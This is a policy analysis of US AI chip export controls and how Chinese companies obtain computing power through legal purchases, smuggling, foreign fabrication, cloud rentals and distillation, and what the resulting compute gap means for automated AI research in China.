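Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says current trends point to AI that can design its own successor "given enough compute", but the trials don't show how much is enough. Automated researchers could make it easier to find out. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. It is hard to run with people because no two teams are alike. A company could instead use identical copies of an agent, give them anything from eight chips to several thousand, and then test their best ideas on a large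 model.

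## US chip controls in practice and what gets through them

How much chip controls would slow automated research depends on how many chips they keep from China. The United States has changed its rules repeatedly since 2022, and Chinese companies have obtained American computing power under every version.

### Four years of changing rules

The US introduced its first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, said they aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The limits covered a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800 instead of its A100 and H100. The new chips matched the arithmetic speed of the originals but had slower connections.

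A year later, in October 2023, the department banned those too. It replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size, and extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to discourage resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200 but a great deal of memory bandwidth. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

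In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with an exemption for 18 allies and partners and caps for many other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

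The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 without a grace period. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). The administration relented in July, but by then China was turning against the chip and soon restricted its import.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The terms included a third-party review, a limit tied to US sales and a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. If most were H200s, their combined computing power would have been almost twice that of all China's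 earlier legal purchases. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes the lack of shipments to the Chinese authorities, who had not let their companies buy the chips.

Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, but tells investors to expect no revenue from China. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, like the H100 and H20. The newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remain off limits to China.

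### Four routes to American computing power

Fist and colleagues identify four ways Chinese companies get American-designed chips or the equivalent: licensed sales, smuggling, orders to foreign chip factories through companies in third countries, and remote access (renting chips in a data centre abroad). ChinaTalk estimated the volumes in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their arithmetic speed.

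| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

H20s make up almost half of the legal purchases, and this unit undervalues them. ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, because that work depends heavily on memory. Automated researchers are finished models, so if an H20 can run as many of them as an H100 can, China's legal purchases are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s for that purpose. Limits based on arithmetic speed therefore constrain training and experiments more than running automated researchers.

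Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China. Prosecutors and journalists have made specific allegations about fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of those. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China.

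The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. One new case can change such estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Customs data suggest that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them.

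None of these estimates separates out the chips that Chinese companies order from foreign factories. ChinaTalk counts chips by designer, so a Chinese-designed chip made in a Taiwanese factory would count as Chinese. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to check their customers more carefully in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), but Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the government was choosing not to enforce its limits on orders like these.

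Remote access is probably the largest route around the controls and certainly the least understood. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, though she thinks the true figure is close to the lower end. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and colleagues work, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

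It now looks as if Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which Fist and colleagues called the best Chinese model in August, on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. ChinaTalk had doubted that such runs were possible because of the delay in sending data between distant sites, but a training run needs fast connections inside a data centre, and the people running it can be anywhere.

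### The Megaspeed affair

The other large smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Such rentals were generally legal at the time. But Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Nobody has proved in court that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

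Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times finding that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026.

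By then the case had become a political scandal. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board. The scandal gave new momentum to export-control bills that had been moving slowly through Congress.

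### How a 50-fold lead became a tenfold one

China would be much further behind if it had only the chips it could make. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. That is a 43- to 111-fold lead, in line with the 50- to 100-fold production lead that Fist and colleagues report. They estimate that the US lead in usable computing power is only about tenfold, and attribute the difference to the four routes.

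The tenfold figure comes from then-unpublished work by Fist and colleagues, but other estimates are at least as unfavourable to the controls. If everyone outside China could use the 17 million H100-equivalents left over in ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world would have only six times China's computing power. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a sevenfold gap, though this counts chips by location and so misses computing power rented from abroad. A single year's production also isn't directly comparable with a stock that includes chips China bought before the rules tightened.

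With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75, a project with a fiftieth to a hundredth of its rival's chips would do fully automated research 19 to 32 times more slowly. A project with a tenth of the chips would be 5.6 times slower, and one with a sixth would be 3.8 times slower. The leaks have therefore removed most of the controls' potential effect on automated research, though the remaining handicap is still large. These figures treat each country as a single project, which could overstate or understate the gap between the countries' leading companies.

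### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule that was its first serious attempt to close the rental route. The rule took effect three days later. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

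Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in China or have their ultimate parent there. The provision treats Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran, the same way. The data centre's operator also needs permission if it later starts renting its chips to such companies above the limit.

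The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 standard servers, would exceed the limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so would 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Linked data centres that pool their resources count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings.

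Suppliers must also investigate their customers' customers. A company selling chips to a foreign data centre has to obtain the centre's records on who rents from it and who owns or controls those renters. If the data centre can't or won't provide the records, the government presumes that the supplier knew about any prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

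A separate provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. This brings the number of countries under such requirements to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but American companies get no exemption from the worldwide rule on data centres. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled, and requires a licence when the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

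The rule has two gaps that could matter for automated research. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips aren't exported. Data centres also don't count computing power that they provide only for recommending products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. The same chips could run automated researchers, so the size of this gap depends on how well their use is checked. Officials will also decide licence applications case by case, and a lenient department could approve most of them.

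Unlike earlier controls, the rule might reduce the stock of chips that Chinese companies already use, because an operator in Malaysia can stop renting them out. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks they rent, China's total computing power would fall by 36% and fully automated research would slow by a factor of about 1.4. Research at a company that rented four-fifths of its computing power would slow by a factor of 3.3.

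The legal basis for this is weak, however, which would help a data centre operator that challenged the rule in court. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. It now maintains that a 2023 rule has always required a licence for chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

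### What 750 H100s could do for AI researchers

In Greenblatt and Lifland's imagined company, each AI researcher takes ten H100s to run and works 50 times as fast as a person. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s could run 75 such researchers, but it would have no chips left for experiments. If it instead used a fifth of its chips to run researchers, as the imagined company does, it would have 15 AI researchers and 600 H100s for everything else.

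For small experiments, 600 H100s are plenty, since about half of the past innovations that Barnett studied took no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. But Barnett's trends imply that a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, which 750 H100s would need about 39 days to perform at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The company could therefore run about nine experiments of that size a year, while a rival with 2 million H100s could run over 2,600 times as many.

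The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company could exceed it in total by renting from several unconnected data centres. Separate clusters would work poorly for a large training run but adequately for automated researchers working independently. The rule is therefore better at preventing Chinese companies from training large models abroad than from running automated research there.

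A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as software improves. If the compute needed to run an AI researcher keeps halving every six months, as Forethought estimates, 750 H100s could run 300 AI researchers after one year and 1,200 after two. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain its effect.

WilmerHale calls the limit of 12 million TPP "notably low". The abandoned Diffusion Rule let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. The limit is low for a data centre business, but for a developer of automated researchers it might soon stop being low.

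### What Congress may add

Officials can withdraw a rule as easily as they issued it, but the bills before Congress would put several restrictions into law. The status of those bills in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Bill | What it would add | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, and limits on remote access through overseas data centres | Cleared for the final defence bill |
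| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Tighter controls on chipmaking machines, which Washington would press allies to adopt | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power to require licences for remote access | Passed the House in January 2026, not yet law |

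Congress has passed a defence bill, which sets military policy, every year for half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures to the bill, Eastland reports. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign because Trump wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Negotiators dropped an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The act, which the Senate passed in 2025, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

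The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed a good deal since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the original bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. The current version would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales, which the government already forbids. If the bill became law around the new year, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, covering the period when the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to arrive.

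The MATCH Act would write existing controls on chipmaking machines into law and give allies 150 days to adopt equally strict ones, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* An earlier version would also have banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would let them do so with American permission.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would settle most doubts about whether the Commerce Department may regulate chip rentals. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes it as covering data centres and cloud services outside an adversary's own territory, which could include data centres in the United States. The bill isn't among the three measures in the defence package, though the White House has added its own provisions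 on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### The case against tighter controls

American companies bear much of the cost. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). Fist and colleagues reply that chips are scarce, so every one that goes to China is one fewer for American organisations. This is a good answer for the H200 and Blackwell chips, which have other buyers, but not for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China and couldn't sell elsewhere. Huang himself told senators in December 2026 that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

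A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the controls will create foreign competitors. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But when Washington approved H200 sales to China, Beijing blocked them, which suggests that relaxing the controls would not win back the Chinese market. Huawei also has little to offer outside China yet. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

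The Townhall article also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the proposed chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection has weakened since Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies abroad to install software that can report where its processors are. Fist and colleagues think reliable tracking would allow more exports to friendly countries, because sellers could show the chips had stayed there.

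Third countries have a stronger complaint. A Malaysian data centre company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing only a monthly report. Holland & Knight says chip designers in Israel can't qualify for authorised status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. Licences may soften the effect, but nobody outside the department knows how freely it will grant them.

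There is also a case for leaving rentals alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the government may have tolerated them because they showed it what Chinese companies were doing, preserved sales for American cloud services and gave it leverage to use later. That leverage could be more useful once AI does the research, since a government that saw a rival's research accelerating could cut off rented chips at once but could do nothing about chips in China. To use the leverage, the government would need to know who was renting what. King was not aware of any provider that reported its Chinese customers' use to the US government, and ChinaTalk got no figures from any of the four major American cloud companies it asked.

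## What a smaller chip supply has done to Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies have had far fewer chips than their American rivals since 2022, but no shortage of capable researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. The past four years are therefore the closest thing to an experiment on how a chip shortage affects AI research. The effect of the shortage is hard to isolate, though, because Chinese companies also had less money than American ones, found ways around the export controls and could copy American models.

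### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead in compute run from threefold to a hundredfold, mostly because they compare different things.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3-fold |
| AI supercomputers located in each country, early 2025 | 5-fold |
| Computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 7-fold |
| Computing power each country can use, 2026 | 10-fold |
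| The world's largest AI data centre and one of China's largest, 2026 | 14-fold |
| Computing power of the leading companies, including rentals, 2026 | 16-fold |
| Computing power of newly made chips, 2026 | 50- to 100-fold |

The lowest figure comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which projected that America would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It counts Nvidia's H20 as one chip, though an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power, so the 1.9 million chips of this class in China's total are equivalent to about 285,000 H100s. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip numbers. Jensen Huang's claim that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips is even less informative because, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out, that count includes the chips in cars and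 washing machines.

The fivefold figure, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI's sevenfold figure both count hardware by location, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Fist and colleagues include those chips in their tenfold estimate. A later Institute for Progress estimate, which compares the leading companies, is about 16-fold, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Estimates based on chip production give the largest lead because they leave out every American chip that reaches Chinese users. An earlier Institute for Progress estimate for chips made in 2026 was 21-fold or 49-fold, depending on which of two number formats it used to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

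China's own total is also uncertain. ChinaTalk checked its count of China's chips by estimating how much work they do, and got a nearly identical total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This match gives only limited support to the count, because the second estimate depends on an assumed usage rate. ChinaTalk found that the work needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of all Chinese AI chips were in use at any moment. Rates of 10–30%, the range it considered plausible, give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. ServerNews reported that by October 2026 the Institute for Progress was putting the total at 4.6 million.

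In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei has at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site could use, and from that how many chips it held. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing as well.

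CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips. China can probably still build a cluster of that size. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI projects that each of these chips will have about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would equal at least about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger. But the American cluster Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

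Export controls may not have caused the whole gap in computing power between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Goldman Sachs projected that the big American technology companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). That 7.5-fold gap is about as large as the gap in computing power located in each country. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan named both export controls and a lack of capital as constraints, particularly for start-ups. However, low spending is partly a result of the controls, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Companies that pay smugglers would presumably buy more chips if they could do so legally.

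### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Some estimates measure how far models that anyone can download lag behind proprietary American ones. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of task length.

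These figures probably understate the American lead, because they are based on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag for this reason.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leader's models are. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag is therefore a gap of about 8 points at the newer pace, but only 3.5 at the older one.

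### Why a large gap makes a short lag

Fist and colleagues estimate that America's tenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of about eight months. They think tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over 100-fold, but would add only several months to the lead. They hope for a total lead of more than two years and expect about seven months of it to come from stopping distillation, so "several" must mean at least nine or so.

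This is a small effect for a tenfold cut in a rival's chips, mainly because everyone's stock grows so fast. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a country that always has a tenth of the leader's chips has as many today as the leader had 23 months ago. If it had similar researchers but learned nothing from the leader, it would repeat the leader's progress about 23 months later. That lag is the same whatever exponent compute has in the production function.

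If the country instead learned of every new algorithm immediately, it would only have to make up for its smaller training runs. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chip stocks growing 3.3-fold, that would take 12 months. The table shows the same calculation for larger gaps.

| American lead in chips | Lag if China learns nothing from America | Lag if China learns every algorithm at once |
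|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 23 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 28 months | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 46 months | 24 months |

Each further tenfold cut adds as many months as the first. The Institute for Progress estimated from past gains in capability from compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which is close to the last column. A large compute advantage can therefore produce only a modest lead even if chips matter a great deal. If chip stocks stopped growing, the 12-month lag in the table would become about 25 months.

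The actual lag of seven to nine months is shorter than any figure in the table. Chinese companies have therefore done better than one would expect even if American companies had given them every algorithm. They might use their chips more efficiently, a few might have more chips than the national figures suggest, or they might be copying more than algorithms.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example cited to show that Chinese laboratories can make up for fewer chips by using them more efficiently. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and gave its training cost as $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits the efficiency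 to better memory management and AI-generated training data, and concludes that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits rather than being held back by them.

DeepSeek's savings were real, but the $6 million covered only the final training run. If final runs took about 12% of its research and development compute, as they did at Z.ai, all of that compute would have cost nearly $50 million. DeepSeek also trained the model on H800s, which complied with the first US rules but matched the H100's arithmetic speed. Its success is therefore better evidence that those rules were weak than that a company can do well with poor chips.

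DeepSeek's later experience weakens the case that efficiency can substitute for good chips. Its attempt to use Huawei chips delayed training of its next model, and most of its customers' requests still ran on Western hardware, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a more recent model on banned American chips.

Efficiency gains would offset the chip shortage only if they also gave China a lasting advantage. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, because American companies adopt Chinese innovations and can run more experiments to find their own. Scarcity may push researchers towards methods that need less computing power, but there is little sign that it leads to more discoveries overall.

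### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. But a joint American and British assessment found that its cyber abilities were significantly below those of the latest American models, according to Heffernan.

The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. China's embassy calls the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the White House is right, K3 is mainly evidence of a gap in the controls, since renting chips abroad was generally legal. It wouldn't show what a company can do without advanced chips, because Moonshot would have had some of the best. To judge how efficient Moonshot was, outsiders would also need to know how many chips it used and for how long.

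GLM-5, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), might be a better example of success without American hardware. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) describes it as relying entirely on Chinese chips. But Z.ai reportedly postponed releases in November 2026 after losing access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The delay suggests that Z.ai could not do everything with Chinese chips.

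### Distillation

American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distillation lets another company skip most of those attempts by training its own model on the first model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from one of its stronger models, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

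Companies often distil their own models, which is uncontroversial. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale, unauthorised extraction from American models on behalf of a foreign adversary. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Fist and colleagues estimate that distillation is worth about seven months, a figure they take from American industry. The Institute for Progress later estimated 6.5 months, which is the difference between the 13-month lead it expected from compute and the 6.5-month lead it observed. It calibrated its estimate against DeepSeek's published experiments, but that evidence is scarce. Some of those months could easily come from other kinds of copying. ChinaTalk notes that followers also learn from published research and stolen secrets, and buy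 training data for much less once it is a few months old. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, finding that distillation helps enormously with some skills and much less with others, and that most of it is harmless processing of existing data.

Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The benefit to Chinese companies may fall by much less. Even 1% of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although frontier models need far more. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, but customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses. Chinese companies can run that code to check it and train on whatever works.

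Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips either. Fist and colleagues point out that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to the American model it is distilled from, the less it can learn. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead.

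Distillation would help much less if American companies kept their best models for their own research, because outsiders have to query a model to copy it. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. The gap between the two sides' public models might barely change while the gap between the models they use for research grows. Automating research would give American companies more reason to delay releases, because they would want the chips for their own research, though they would still need money from customers.

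### Three readings of the record

Anthropic concludes that a lack of compute holds Chinese companies back, and that they have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. This fits the calculation above, in which Chinese companies do better than free algorithms alone could explain. But the argument is hard to disprove, because Anthropic can attribute strong Chinese models to loopholes and distillation, and weak ones to the controls. The best test would be a Chinese company that matched the frontier on a known number of chips without copying American models.

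Chatham House argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and the smuggling, rentals and distillation since 2022 support this. But these leaks haven't defeated the controls. Even with them, America has about ten times as much usable compute as China. Chatham House would add limits on training compute, restrictions on what users can do with models and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. At least the first of these is another limit on compute, so Chatham House is arguing against relying on export controls alone.

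Brookings argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is near, because delaying China by a few years could then give America a decisive advantage. Otherwise, the controls cost American companies sales for little benefit. It favoured looser controls in February 2026 because it thought progress from scaling had "hit a wall". METR's measurements since then show the opposite, and the AI Futures Project now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027. By Brookings' reasoning, the case for strict controls has become stronger.

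### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Chinese executives mostly agree with Anthropic about chips. After Washington restricted chip rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's chip shortage could worsen over the next two years. These statements are fairly credible because executives rarely gain by telling investors about delays. However, a chip shortage can be an excuse for a weak model.

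Z.ai's Tang Jie is more confident. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get the first choice of Chinese ones. Smaller companies such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have smaller reserves and must keep releasing models to raise money.

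Some of the clearest shortages have been of computing capacity for running models rather than training them. After releasing GLM-4.7, Z.ai capped daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their previous level because demand had overwhelmed its servers, according to an Asia Society publication. Automated researchers would need the same kind of capacity. Kimi K3 is so large that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips, though one such installation can handle many tasks at once.

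### Automated research in China

There is little public evidence of how far Chinese companies have automated their research. The quality of their coding agents is the best indirect evidence, since much of AI research is software work. Chinese models are closest to American ones in this area, and have copied the most from them, according to ChinaTalk. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese distillers, roughly 13 million of them from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding agents. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on a coding-agent test, at less than a fifth of the cost. Chinese companies therefore probably have the tools to automate a good deal of routine research, but good coding agents don't show that AI can choose which experiments to run.

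Anthropic says that Chinese companies also use American models to speed up their research. A company that does this uses American chips without buying or renting them, because Claude runs in data centres that serve Anthropic. Limits on chips can't stop this unless American companies can tell who their customers are. Relying on American models is also risky for a Chinese company, since an American supplier could cut off its access overnight.

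### From human research to automated research

The record since 2022 comes from research led by people, and China has plenty of talented researchers. The chip shortage reduced the experiments and training runs they could do, but not the number of researchers. Once AI does the research, a company with a tenth of the chips will also be able to run only about a tenth as many automated researchers of a given quality. China's supply of talented people would then make up for less of the shortage than it does today.

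The effect of chip growth doesn't depend on who does the research. If China always had a tenth of America's chips and learned nothing from American companies, it would reach fully automated research about 23 months after them. If it kept copying them as successfully as it has so far, the delay would be closer to seven months. But if the whole frontier sped up 1.9-fold, as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, a seven-month lag would equal about 15 points on Epoch AI's index instead of about 8.

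Copying is also the part of this history most likely to change if AI research is automated. If the leading companies kept their best automated researchers private, Chinese companies would have to steal them or develop their own.

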